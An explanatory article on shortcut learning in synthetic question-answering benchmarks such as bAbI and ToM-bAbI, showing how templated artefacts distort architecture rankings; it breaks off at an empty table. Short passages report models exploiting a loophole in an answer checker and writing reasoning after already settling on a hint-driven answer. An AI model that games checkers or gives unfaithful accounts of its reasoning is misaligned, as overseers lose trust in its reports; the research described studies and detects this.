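# Shortcut learning and dataset artefacts in synthetic question-answering benchmarks, and what they do to comparisons between neural architectures

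## Synthetic question answering tests and the networks they compare

A synthetic benchmark is a test generated by a computer program, usually one that fills sentence templates with facts from a small simulated world. In question answering, each item has a short text, a question about it and the correct answer, which the program can work out because it also runs the simulation. Machine learning researchers have long used such tests to compare neural networks, especially their architectures. A network's architecture is its layers, memory and connections, as distinct from its training data and training procedure.

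A program that writes thousands of test items from a handful of templates leaves regularities in them. Some of these predict the answer without the reasoning the designers intended to test. Researchers call such regularities artefacts, and they use "shortcut" for a rule that scores well only because of an artefact. If one network learns a shortcut and another does not, the gap between their scores may have little to do with reasoning. This has to be checked for each test and the networks compared on it. This section starts with bAbI, a suite of 20 tasks from Facebook AI Research, because its easiest task is small enough to analyse completely.

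### Why researchers generate tests by program

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced bAbI in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* as an alternative to existing reading tests, which they found unsatisfactory. One of those tests had 660 stories with questions, and another drew on school science exams. Almost every question in either required several skills at once, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, deduction and common sense, so builders learned little from a system's failure about what to fix. Weston and colleagues wanted tasks that worked more like software tests, each checking one behaviour, so that success or failure would "unequivocally provide feedback" about what a system can do.

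The bAbI generator works like an old text adventure game. Characters walk between locations and pick up, drop and hand over objects, under constraints such as not being able to take an object that someone else is holding. A small grammar then turns each command into English and varies the verbs, so that *get* may become "picked up", "grabbed" or "took". Because the simulator tracks the true state of the world, it can automatically supply the answer to each question and identify the sentences that support it. Researchers can generate as much data as they like and change one thing at a time. The public code, *bAbI tasks*, has settings for the number of inference steps in a path-finding question and for how often pronouns appear, and it can print a story as bare symbols instead of English.

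Later work has added other reasons for using synthetic tests. Questions from public datasets can leak into the text on which language models train. *BABILong* (2024), which buries bAbI's sentences in long stretches of irrelevant text, rests partly on the argument that generated items avoid this leakage. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that when researchers train a language model on ordinary text at a size universities can afford, the random starting point and the order of the data can by themselves move accuracy by 2–4%, enough to hide a small gain from a new design. Small synthetic runs cost little to repeat. Each training run in *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), a set of 16 synthetic tasks, took about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Allen-Zhu's 2026 sequel in *Physics of Language Models* puts a single run of an 8-billion-parameter model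 at roughly $100,000. It also scores its models on *BABILong*, so researchers still compare architectures on tests descended from bAbI.

Weston and colleagues argued that a learner that fails a task will probably fail on real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. They cautioned that a learner that solves all twenty may still be far from full understanding, and said its builders should show that it works on real data too. This is a little at odds with the word "unequivocally", since it makes a failure much more informative than a success. They set the pass mark at 95%, after training on 1,000 questions, and acknowledged that both figures were arbitrary.

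### The first bAbI task

Task 1 consists of questions about where somebody is. A story might run as follows:

1. John moved to the garden.
2. Mary journeyed to the kitchen.
3. Sandra went back to the office.
4. Mary travelled to the bathroom.
5. Daniel went to the kitchen.
6. John moved to the hallway.

The question is *Where is Mary?* and the answer is *bathroom*, which sentence 4 supports.

*Deconstructing bAbI Task 1*, an analysis of the released data, finds only four people (John, Mary, Sandra, Daniel), five verb phrases (went to, went back to, moved to, journeyed to, travelled to) and six places (bathroom, bedroom, office, hallway, kitchen, garden), which make 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible statements. The 19-word vocabulary consists of the ten people and places, the words *went*, *back*, *moved*, *journeyed*, *travelled*, *to* and *the*, and *where* and *is* for the questions. The training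 and test sets have 200 stories each. Every story has ten statements with a question after every second one, so each set has 1,000 questions. On average, six statements precede a question, which agrees with the figure in *What's my model inside of?* (2024).

One rule answers every question: find the last sentence that names the person, and return the place in it.

The last-mention rule is the intended solution to task 1, though it can look like a cheat because it is so short and so little like reasoning. The only command available in the task is *go*, nobody can be in two places, and the text reports every move. The whole state of the world is therefore a list of four people and their places. Each sentence overwrites one entry, and each question reads one. The last-mention rule tracks that list from the text, so it gives the right answer on any story the generator can produce, and it would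 still do so with longer stories or a larger cast.

An even shorter rule is to return the place in the last sentence of the story, whoever that sentence is about. On the story above it gives *hallway*, which is wrong. But if a generator nearly always asked about the person who had just moved, the rule would score close to 100% on that generator's own test set. It would be a shortcut, because its accuracy would collapse once the questions covered all four people evenly. Both rules are simple, so simplicity doesn't distinguish them.

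A perfect score on task 1 shows only that the network has learned, from examples, to look up the latest statement about a name. Weston and colleagues cared about the learning and saw no point in hand-coded solutions, though this task would be easy to hand-code. Learning it was not trivial for the networks of 2015. In their experiments, an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that reads word by word and keeps a running summary, answered 50% of the task 1 questions correctly, and a classifier built on short word sequences answered 36%. The last-mention rule fails in some other bAbI tasks, such as task 9, where a sentence may say that Fred is no longer in the office.

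### How five architectures would read the story

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes a memory network, which keeps every sentence, that learns from questions and answers alone, without the notes on supporting sentences. The network adds up word vectors (lists of numbers) to make a vector mᵢ for each sentence *i* and a vector u for the question. It multiplies u with each mᵢ to get a match score, then rescales the scores into weights pᵢ that sum to one. It uses these weights to compute the sum o = Σ pᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is a second vector for sentence *i*, and a final layer picks the answer word from o and u. For *Where is Mary?*, sentences 2 and 4 should match best, as both contain *Mary*. Their words alone do not show which came later, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues added a learned vector to each sentence for its distance from the question. The network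 can then give the *bathroom* sentence more weight than the *kitchen* sentence. It can also repeat the look-up by adding o to u and matching again, and each pass is called a "hop". Task 1 needs only one hop in principle, while finding an object that somebody has carried off takes two.

The recurrent entity network, or EntNet, discards each sentence after reading it and keeps only what it has written to a fixed number of memory slots. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* and used 20 slots in their bAbI experiments. Slot *j* has a key wⱼ, which stays constant during reading, and a content hⱼ, which changes. When a sentence vector s arrives, each slot computes a gate, gⱼ = σ(s·hⱼ + s·wⱼ), where σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The gate opens if the sentence resembles the slot's key or its current content, and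 the slot then blends in the new information. The network rescales the content to a fixed length, which makes older information fade. If one key has come to stand for Mary, the network writes *kitchen* into her slot at sentence 2, replaces it with *bathroom* at sentence 4, and leaves the slot unchanged at the other sentences. It then uses the question to select that slot. To test whether slots track entities in this way, Henaff and colleagues tied the keys to the words for people, objects and places and examined a task 2 story. They found the correct location in the slot of every character and object.

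*A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) describes a relation network, which processes sentences in pairs. It takes up to 20 sentences before the question, tags each with its position and runs an LSTM over each one separately to get a vector oᵢ. A small network g processes every pair of sentences together with the question q, and a second network f turns the sum of the results into a one-word answer, f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q)). Six sentences make 36 ordered pairs, counting each sentence with itself. The useful pair here is sentences 2 and 4, from which g can extract that both concern Mary and that 4 is later, although a simpler network would be enough for task 1.

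In the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced and which underlies most current language models, each position in the input draws information directly from other positions, and a stack of layers repeats the operation. It has no slots or separate memory. One layer could add to the representation of the word *bathroom* the information that its sentence concerns Mary. In the next, the question could attend to the place words that now carry *Mary* and use position information to select the latest. *Universal Transformers* (2018) reports that a standard transformer did poorly on bAbI, but a variant that can adjust its number of processing steps did very well. The variant's attention starts out evenly spread and concentrates step by step on the supporting sentences.

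A state space model (SSM) reads words in order without storing them. Instead, it keeps a fixed-size state h, which it updates with each input x roughly as hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made B and the size of the update depend on the current input, so that the network can retain some words and ignore others. Because the question comes after the story, the state must hold everyone's latest place, not just Mary's. Four people in six places make 6⁴ = 1,296 arrangements, a little over ten bits, so task 1 requires little memory, but the requirement grows with the number of facts. Gu and Dao explain that attention avoids this problem by not compressing the context at all, though it needs much more computation on long inputs.

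In principle, then, all five can carry out the last-mention rule, so a difference between them on task 1 would reflect what they learn in training. Allen-Zhu argues in a 2026 study that whether training can find a solution matters far more than whether one exists.

### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

bAbI's test questions come from the same generator as its training questions, with the same settings. That makes them an in-distribution test. Zuhri and colleagues likewise hold out 3,000 items per task in the same format as the training data. Such a test catches a network that has merely memorised its training stories. It cannot distinguish the last-mention rule from some other rule that happens to agree with it on nearly everything the generator produces.

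An out-of-distribution test keeps the task but changes the settings or the combinations. For task 1, the test stories might be 60 sentences long, or Mary might visit the kitchen when she never did in training. Henaff and colleagues tested longer sequences on another synthetic task, in which two agents move around a grid. They trained an EntNet on sequences of up to 20 steps. Its error was still zero at 40 steps and reached 8% at 80, which they took as a sign that it had learned the dynamics of the grid world. This is better evidence of that than a perfect score at 20 steps would be. However, Allen-Zhu's 2025 study avoids an emphasis on length, on the ground that success with longer inputs depends too much on random seeds and training order to rank architectures.

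### From a score to a claim about design

When one network scores higher than another on a test, researchers openly infer that its design is better at the skill being tested. Santoro and colleagues took their relation network's passes on 18 of the 20 bAbI tasks as a demonstration of broad reasoning capabilities. Henaff and colleagues gave an EntNet and a memory network the same simple sentence encoding, found mean errors of 10.9% and 15.6% respectively, and concluded that the architecture has an important effect.

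Sometimes the inference is a good one. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared memory networks that differed only in the number of hops. On task 2, where the answer depends on two sentences, one hop gave an error of 62.0% and two hops gave 15.6%. On task 1 the figures were 0.8% and zero. The extra hop helped a great deal where the task called for it and hardly at all where it did not. Comparisons between whole architectures are rarely so clean, and they need a good deal more to be true:

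1. A high score requires the skill. If a shortcut earns the same score, the ranking may only record which network found the shortcut.
2. The skill in the task is the skill in the claim. Zuhri and colleagues, who compare 24 architectures, warn that success on one task does not establish the broader capability. Going from "finds the last mention of a name" to "reasons" is a very large step.
3. The networks had the same help. The original memory network scored 100% on task 1 against the LSTM's 50%, but Weston and colleagues had told it during training which sentences mattered, and they said themselves that this put the LSTM at a disadvantage. A relation network receives its text already cut into sentences, and Santoro and colleagues could not say how much that was worth.
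4. The networks had equally careful training, and the gap exceeds the spread between repeated runs. Allen-Zhu's 2026 study tunes the learning rate of every model, baselines included, and matches data and size. In the bAbI literature, Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept the best of ten runs, while Santoro and colleagues relied on one.
5. The test can tell the designs apart. With 10,000 training examples, both the EntNet and the memory network make no errors on task 1. That is compatible with their being equally good at tracking people, and also with the task being too easy to reveal a difference.
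6. The order holds beyond one setting. In Henaff and colleagues' results with 10,000 training examples per task, the EntNet failed none of the 20 tasks and the memory network, in a larger version than usual, failed three. With 1,000 examples the EntNet failed 15 and the memory network 11.

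## Why networks learn shortcuts and how a shortcut changes a ranking

### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify the rules a network could learn by the data on which they work. Many rules do not fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new data from the same distribution, which is overfitting. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution tests, where the intended rule still works.

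"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from the whole of the layer below, easily learned to sort such pictures. But it had learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer in training, so nothing in the data indicated which rule was intended. A footnote adds that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. Two architectures can therefore learn different rules from identical data, and one may avoid a shortcut only because its design rules it out.

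Psychologists know the problem from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. In 1907 Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's involuntary movements. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

### Careless generators and regular tasks

Some regularities in a synthetic benchmark are mistakes in the generator. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse an example in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. Each of their sequences contains a trigger symbol twice, and after the second trigger the network has to repeat the symbol that followed the first, much like looking up a name in a story. In the training data, the filler before the first trigger is as long as the filler between the first answer and the second trigger. If both stretches have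 ℓ symbols, the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer is at ℓ + 2, which equals (T + 1)/2. A network can therefore get every training item right by copying the symbol halfway along, without comparing triggers. This rule fails when the two stretches differ in length. Drawing the two lengths independently would remove the artefact without changing the task.

Other regularities belong to the task itself. Anything times zero is zero, however the data is generated. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models that learn arithmetic modulo 38, where a factor of 0, 2 or 19 often makes the answer 0 regardless of the intermediate result. Throughout training, the models skipped the intermediate step more often on prompts with these factors.

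A person who sees a multiplication by zero and writes 0 has reasoned correctly, so it is hard to call this shortcut cheating. But a benchmark full of such items measures step-by-step calculation poorly. Its designer can fix that only by choosing other items or scoring these separately, not by tidying up the generator. Logic problems raise the same difficulty.

### Paired questions, with and without a shortcut

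Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, measured the effect of increasing the share of shortcut questions in the training data. No existing dataset marked which questions had a shortcut, so they used a program to build two from SQuAD, a large collection of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages. Each entry has a shortcut version and a challenging version that requires the network to recognise a paraphrase.

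The shortcut in one dataset is question word matching. For the question *When did Luther graduate?*, the passage gives 1501 as the year he entered university and 1506 as the year he received his master's degree, so a reader has to connect graduating with receiving a degree. In the shortcut version, the program deletes the sentence with 1501. This leaves only one date, and the word *when* is enough to find it. The other dataset uses simple matching, where the network finds the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Its challenging version contains only a reworded answer sentence, produced by machine translation into German, then Chinese, then back into English. The shortcut version also keeps the original sentence.

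The labels are decent but imperfect. Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found 76 answerable. Of the 36 answerable challenging questions, 30 required the paraphrase, and the shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut questions.

The experiment used two networks: BiDAF, a recurrent network with attention between question and passage, and BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text. The share of shortcut questions in training ranged from 0 to 90%, with five runs at each setting. Answers were scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted answer and the correct one. On the challenging questions of the first dataset, BiDAF's F1 fell from 69% with no shortcut questions in training to 55% when they made up 90%. Scores on the shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. BERT did better overall but showed the same decline.

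Lai and colleagues conclude that a high share of shortcut questions hinders a network from learning the harder skill. Their design supports a slightly weaker claim, because they replaced challenging questions with shortcut ones. When 90% of the questions were shortcuts, BiDAF trained on only about 630 challenging questions instead of 6,306. Some of the drop in performance may come from having fewer examples of the skill. Training on those 630 alone would separate the two effects.

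The order of learning is clearer. When BERT trained on one version of the questions at a time, it reached 90% on the shortcut questions after 250 steps and on the challenging ones after 350. To reach 91%, it needed 96 units in its last layer for the shortcut and 384 for the paraphrase. When a network trained on a mixture, its shortcut score rose first, and a gap between the two scores opened within a few hundred steps. With 10% shortcut questions, BiDAF's gap peaked at 0.27 and then fell only to 0.24. With 90%, its shortcut score settled at about 85%, and its score on challenging questions hardly moved for the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that once the shortcut answers most of the training questions, the few remaining errors have little influence on further training.

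### Why the easier rule wins

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines the predictivity of a feature as the fraction of examples in which it agrees with the correct label, and its availability as how easily a network can extract and use it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a mathematical analysis mainly of linear networks, finds that shortcut features tend to have lower predictivity but higher availability. It also finds that they still contribute more to the output after training has converged.

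Shortcut learning can also be described in terms of rule length. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, assume a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data. Suppose it has to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and its training data are all the strings of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings can be shorter than a rule that compares the counts. If so, the learner picks the list and fails to recognise 000111.

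More data may not stop a network from learning a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, score a rule by the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. In simplified form, suppose the intended rule takes *d* more bits to describe than the shortcut, and the shortcut errs on a fraction *e* of *n* training items, with each error adding *c* bits. The intended rule has the lower total when *n·e·c* > *d*. A large enough dataset will therefore favour the intended rule if the shortcut makes any mistakes, but if it makes none, *e* is zero and no quantity of data from the same generator will help. This is a particular worry for templated tests, where a regularity can hold without exception.

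Even a perfect shortcut doesn't always win, though. Kawata and colleagues prove that their one-layer transformer can learn to match the triggers even though copying from the halfway point would fit every training sequence. What decides it is the variety of filler lengths. They measure this with a ratio that weights the probability *q* of each length ℓ by 1/ℓ and divides the largest of the weighted values by their sum:

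R = max(*q*/ℓ) / Σ(*q*/ℓ)

R is 1 with a single filler length and about 0.14 with ten equally likely lengths from 10 to 19. The network learns to match symbols when R is below a threshold that shrinks as the number of different triggers grows. When R is above a second threshold of the same order, the network fails on some sequences with unequal stretches, even with unlimited training data. This is probably because it has to store a separate link between positions for each length, while one link between matching symbols works for every length.

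Geirhos and colleagues trace a network's preference for some rules over others to its architecture, its training data, the loss function that scores its errors and the optimiser that adjusts its weights. Researchers can therefore attribute shortcut learning to the architecture only if they hold the other three factors fixed.

### Shortcuts in language models

Large pretrained models still rely on shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, reports that when researchers removed the direct shortcuts, performance on questions that chain several facts together fell by nearly a factor of three.

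In a more controlled test, Yang and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions in two ways. In the chain-of-thought version, the network's context contains all its written working at every step. In the recursive version, the network works on each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer. The researchers tried six cues, each planted in the working and matched to the correct answer throughout training. One such cue was an intermediate value equal to the final result. On in-distribution tests, the chain-of-thought version scored at least 99.7% with every cue. When the cue no longer matched the answer, it scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, while the recursive version scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

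This is convincing because the errors followed the cue. Depending on the construction, 69.7% to 99.3% of the chain-of-thought answers were the ones the cue indicated. Yang and colleagues also prove that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate the recursive rule with only a little extra depth and a constant factor more parameters, so it could have implemented the right rule but learned another. The comparison favours the recursive version because every planted cue lay outside its input. It doesn't test cues inside a subproblem, which both versions would receive.

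Removing a cue can also test whether a single answer depended on it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters mathematics and coding problems with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number. They count a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. In another setting, they trained models against an answer checker with a loophole, which in mathematics accepted any number divisible by 5, and removed the loophole instead of a hint. The test misses cases where a model could solve the problem but copied the hint anyway, because the model would still be right without the hint and would count as having reasoned faithfully.

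Zhang and colleagues then looked for a way to detect shortcut reasoning without a second run. They interrupted the model after each step, forced it to answer, and measured how concentrated its probabilities already were. In shortcut responses, the model tended to settle on an answer early and fill in the reasoning afterwards. A detector based on this pattern had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.95 in mathematics and 0.63 to 0.80 in code. GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, judged the written reasoning instead and scored 0.59 to 0.66 in mathematics and 0.22 to 0.63 in code. Written reasoning that looks sound is therefore weak evidence that a model did not use a shortcut.

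In a smaller experiment, reported in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 3.2 million parameters to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. For 70% of the training items, the label followed a cue: whether the first number was at least 5. After ordinary training, the network scored 77.6% on items where the cue agreed with the right answer and 3.2% on items where the cue contradicted it. This is poor evidence about large language models, because the network is tiny and learning the cue let it fit most of its training labels. The test by Yang and colleagues is better because all their training labels were correct.

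### How a shortcut moves a ranking

Suppose a shortcut solves a share *s* of the items in a test. If a network has accuracy *p* on those items and *q* on the rest, then

score = *s·p* + (1 − *s*)·*q*

In an invented example, network X has learned the shortcut perfectly but does badly on the other items (*p* = 1.00, *q* = 0.40). Network Y is a little worse on the shortcut items and better on the others (*p* = 0.90, *q* = 0.60).

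| Share of shortcut items (*s*) | Score of X | Score of Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Y |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | Y |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Y |
| 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | tie |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.84 | X |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | X |

X's lead over Y is 0.10*s* − 0.20(1 − *s*), which is zero at *s* = 2/3. Only the mix of items changes between rows, not the networks. In general, X's lead is *s*(*p*ₓ − *p*ᵧ) + (1 − *s*)(*q*ₓ − *q*ᵧ), which implies four ways a comparison can be distorted.

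Networks tie at the ceiling when they have all mastered the shortcut. If *p* is 1 for both networks, the lead shrinks to (1 − *s*)(*q*ₓ − *q*ᵧ). At *s* = 0.95, a network with *q* = 0.20 scores 0.96 and one with *q* = 0.80 scores 0.99. Both reach bAbI's 95% pass mark, as would a network that got every item wrong where the shortcut fails. In four of the six constructions that Yang and colleagues tested, both versions scored 100.0% before the researchers broke the cue and were at least 80 points apart afterwards.

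The order reverses when one network is better on the shortcut items, the other is better on the rest, and *s* is past the crossing point. Yang and colleagues saw this with one cue, a hidden intermediate value. The chain-of-thought version led 99.7% to 90.3% with the cue intact but trailed 0.3% to 86.0% without it. Leaked test items can also reverse the order, for a different reason. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the best of four models became the worst once leaked items earned no credit.

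Researchers can also attribute a real gain to the wrong cause. Suppose a new memory module raises *p* from 0.80 to 1.00 and leaves *q* at 0.50. With *s* = 0.7, the score rises from 0.71 to 0.85. That gain would persist across repeated runs and careful tuning, but it comes entirely from the shortcut items. Raising *q* from 0.50 to about 0.97 while *p* stayed at 0.80 would produce the same score, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes an unresolved example, an earlier study that obtained dramatic gains from training on synthetic causal problems without investigating whether they reflected reasoning or a shortcut.

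Finally, a test can underrate an architecture that is able to learn the intended rule. The formula treats *q* as fixed, but the BiDAF results suggest that *q* depends on the training data, which in a synthetic benchmark usually share the test set's artefacts. Such an architecture may have a low *q* only because the training data made a shortcut easier to learn. Using a test set without the shortcut does not correct this, because the network may have learned far less from the flawed data than its architecture can learn. To measure what the architecture can learn, researchers have to retrain it on data without the artefact.

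A shortcut does not always change the order. If one network is at least as good as the other on both kinds of item and better on one of them, it leads on any test that contains both kinds. If the two are equally good at the shortcut, the network with the higher *q* leads as long as some items lack the shortcut, but the gap in score is smaller than the gap in *q*. At *s* = 0.8, a difference of 20 points in *q* becomes 4 points in the score, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. With more than two networks, the shortcut leaves the ranking unchanged if they come in the same order on the shortcut items as on the rest.

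## Solving a benchmark with rules read off its templates

Researchers can sometimes show that a benchmark contains a shortcut without training a network. They read the program that generates the items, write a few rules that ignore the information the answers are supposed to depend on, and score the rules on the test set. If the rules answer every item correctly, a high score doesn't require the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Failure is much weaker evidence that the skill is required, because a better set of rules might still succeed.

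A high score from hand-written rules is evidence of a shortcut only if the rules leave out something the task is meant to test. The last-mention rule for bAbI's first task leaves out nothing of that kind, so its perfect score does not show a shortcut. The same is true of an early hand-built solver for the whole of bAbI.

### Eighteen tasks with one logic

Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, sorted bAbI's 20 tasks by their logical form. In 18 of them, they found, every statement comes down to a single relation, in which one thing belongs to another, and the answer follows by chaining. If the football belongs to Mary and Mary belongs to the garden, the football belongs to the garden. The same chain settles what Jessica the mouse is afraid of, given that mice are afraid of cats, and whether the chocolate fits in the box. Lee and colleagues wrote each person, object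 and place as a vector of length one and each statement as a product of two vectors. Chaining is then matrix multiplication:

(f mᵀ)(m gᵀ) = f (mᵀm) gᵀ = f gᵀ

Here f is the football, m is Mary, g is the garden, and mᵀm = 1. Only tasks 17 (relative positions) and 19 (path finding) need several relations at once, such as north and east.

The solver scored 100% on 18 of the test sets, 99.8% on task 5 and 99.5% on task 16. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors to flaws in bAbI. Two test stories in task 5 have wrong answers, and some stories in task 16 are ambiguous. In one of these, two lions are green and one is yellow, and the question is the colour of a fourth lion.

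When Lee and colleagues wrote, the best learned systems they listed had reached only 72% on task 17 and 36% on task 19. They warned that it "could be dangerous" to judge networks by bAbI alone. Researchers usually compared networks on bAbI by counting how many of the 20 tasks each one passed. If 18 of the tasks share one logic, that count is weaker evidence of breadth than it looks. But the 18 tasks do differ in other ways, since some need longer chains of reasoning and some use pronouns, and a network has to learn from examples what Lee and colleagues programmed by hand.

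### Stories about false beliefs

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) cited this analysis as one reason for building a harder benchmark. The new benchmark tests theory of mind, the ability to recognise that other people have their own beliefs, which may be false.

The Sally-Anne experiment, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, tests whether children understand that someone can hold a false belief. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne then moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, but most children under three point to the box. Two control questions, on where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, check that the child has followed the events.

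The dataset of Nematzadeh and colleagues, which later authors call ToM-bAbI, has three kinds of story. The longest runs like this:

1. Anne entered the kitchen.
2. Sally entered the kitchen.
3. The milk is in the fridge.
4. Sally exited the kitchen.
5. Anne moved the milk to the pantry.
6. Anne exited the kitchen.
7. Sally entered the kitchen.

All containers are transparent, so Sally learns where the milk is as soon as she returns. Anne has gone by then and doesn't know that Sally knows. Her belief about Sally's belief is therefore false, which makes this a second-order false-belief story. A plain false-belief story stops after sentence 5. A true-belief story also leaves out sentence 4, so that Sally watches the move. Each story can come with any of four questions:

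| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

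Each item has one such story in the ToM-easy version and several in a row in the ToM version, where the network has to find the relevant part.

### Rules that ignore Sally and Anne

Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, took theory of mind to mean reasoning about another agent. A test of it should then be impossible to solve without information about that agent. They read the templates and wrote rules that use only a few key words and the order of the sentences:

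- If the question contains *beginning*, return the place in the first sentence that mentions the object.
- If it contains *really*, return the place in the last sentence that mentions the object.
- If it contains *look*, find the last *exited* and return the object's latest place before it.
- If it contains *think*, find the first *exited* and return the object's latest place before it.

The last two rules consider only exits after the most recent sentence of the form "the milk is in the fridge". If no exit follows that sentence, they return the object's latest place.

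On the seven-sentence story, the first two rules give *fridge* and *pantry*. For *Where will Sally look for the milk?*, the last *exited* is in sentence 6 and the latest mention of the milk before it is in sentence 5, so the answer is *pantry*. For the question about what Anne thinks, the first *exited* is in sentence 4 and the latest mention of the milk before it is in sentence 3, so the answer is *fridge*. All four answers are right. A plain false-belief story has only one exit, so both belief questions get *fridge*. A true-belief story has no exit, and both get *pantry*.

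The rules never check who left. Suppose a third person, Oliver, leaves just before Anne moves the milk, while Sally stays and watches. Sally will look in the pantry, but the rules return *fridge*. ToM-bAbI contains no such story because its templates fix who leaves and when. This shortcut therefore scores 100% on both ToM-easy and ToM.

### What the networks had learned from the templates

The rules show that a network could get full marks without following anybody's beliefs, but not that any network used these particular rules. An earlier experiment suggests that the networks did something cruder. At test time, Nematzadeh and colleagues gave each line of the story a 10% chance of being preceded by a random irrelevant sentence, such as "Phone rang". These sentences make no difference to the rules of Le and colleagues, but they cut the relation network's accuracy on ToM from 94.3% to 76.8%,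 the EntNet's from 93.7% to 88.6% and the memory network's from 82.4% to 77.0%. If the networks relied on the position of sentences in the template, that would explain the drops.

Many of the memory network's training runs on ToM-easy failed on the first-order question, although people find the second-order question harder. The answer table shows a possible reason: the two kinds of false-belief story look much alike, but they require different answers to the first-order question and the same answer to the second-order one. Nematzadeh and colleagues tested this by mislabelling the data so that the first-order answers also agreed. Median accuracy rose to nearly 100% everywhere, which suggests that the network could distinguish two types of story but not three.

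*Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models* (Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers, analyses where the memory network directs its attention in these stories. The researchers equate the network's success on a question with classifying the type of task, which they say explains both its failures at test time and how well it generalises to new training conditions. A network that recognises the template and recalls the matching answer can succeed without representing what Sally saw.

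### Failure at 94% and success at 94%

Nematzadeh and colleagues reported that every network failed on ToM, while Le and colleagues ran the same three families of networks and reported that they did very well. Much of this disagreement is over what counts as success. The earlier study required accuracy above 95%, so the relation network failed with 94.3% and the EntNet with 93.7%. In the later study, they scored 94.4% and 94.9%, respectively.

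Only the memory network's score changed much, from 82.4% to 90.7%. Le and colleagues asked the earlier team about the difference, got no clear explanation, and suggested that they might have tuned their own networks more thoroughly.

Memory size is another possible explanation for the improvement. Nematzadeh and colleagues let the network store 50 sentences. When they cut this to 10, accuracy on first-order questions about false-belief stories, the hardest combination in ToM, rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. They called the gain artificial, because a network that can hold at most two stories has no long text to search. The results from Le and colleagues' memory network are consistent with a short memory. It scored 98.6% on first-order questions but only 71.9% on memory questions, and they attribute the lower score to stories too long for the network to store. The earlier version, with 50 sentences,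 had scored 93% to 94% on memory questions. If this is right, most of the improvement came from no longer storing the distracting part of the test.

### ToMi, a repaired benchmark

Le and colleagues built a replacement, ToMi, meant to break the link between the template and the answer. ToM-bAbI used a separate generator for each type of story, so the absence of the word *exited* was enough to identify a true-belief story. ToMi uses a single randomised generator that tracks every character's beliefs as it writes a story and then determines the story's type. It discards surplus stories until the three types are equally common. It also shuffles the order of exits, moves and returns, has a third character enter and leave, and adds remarks such as "Oliver dislikes the kitchen".

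Each story comes with six questions: memory, reality, and a first-order and a second-order question about each of the two main characters. Le and colleagues count a story as correct only if the network answers all six correctly. Their joint accuracy is the share of such stories:

Acc = (1/|S|) Σₛ Πq 1(âq = aq)

S is the set of stories, the product runs over the questions q about story s, and 1(âq = aq) is 1 if the network's answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. One mistake makes the product zero, so a network can't gain by answering belief questions well at the expense of questions about reality.

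| | ToM-easy, average (%) | ToM, average (%) | ToMi, average (%) | ToMi, joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
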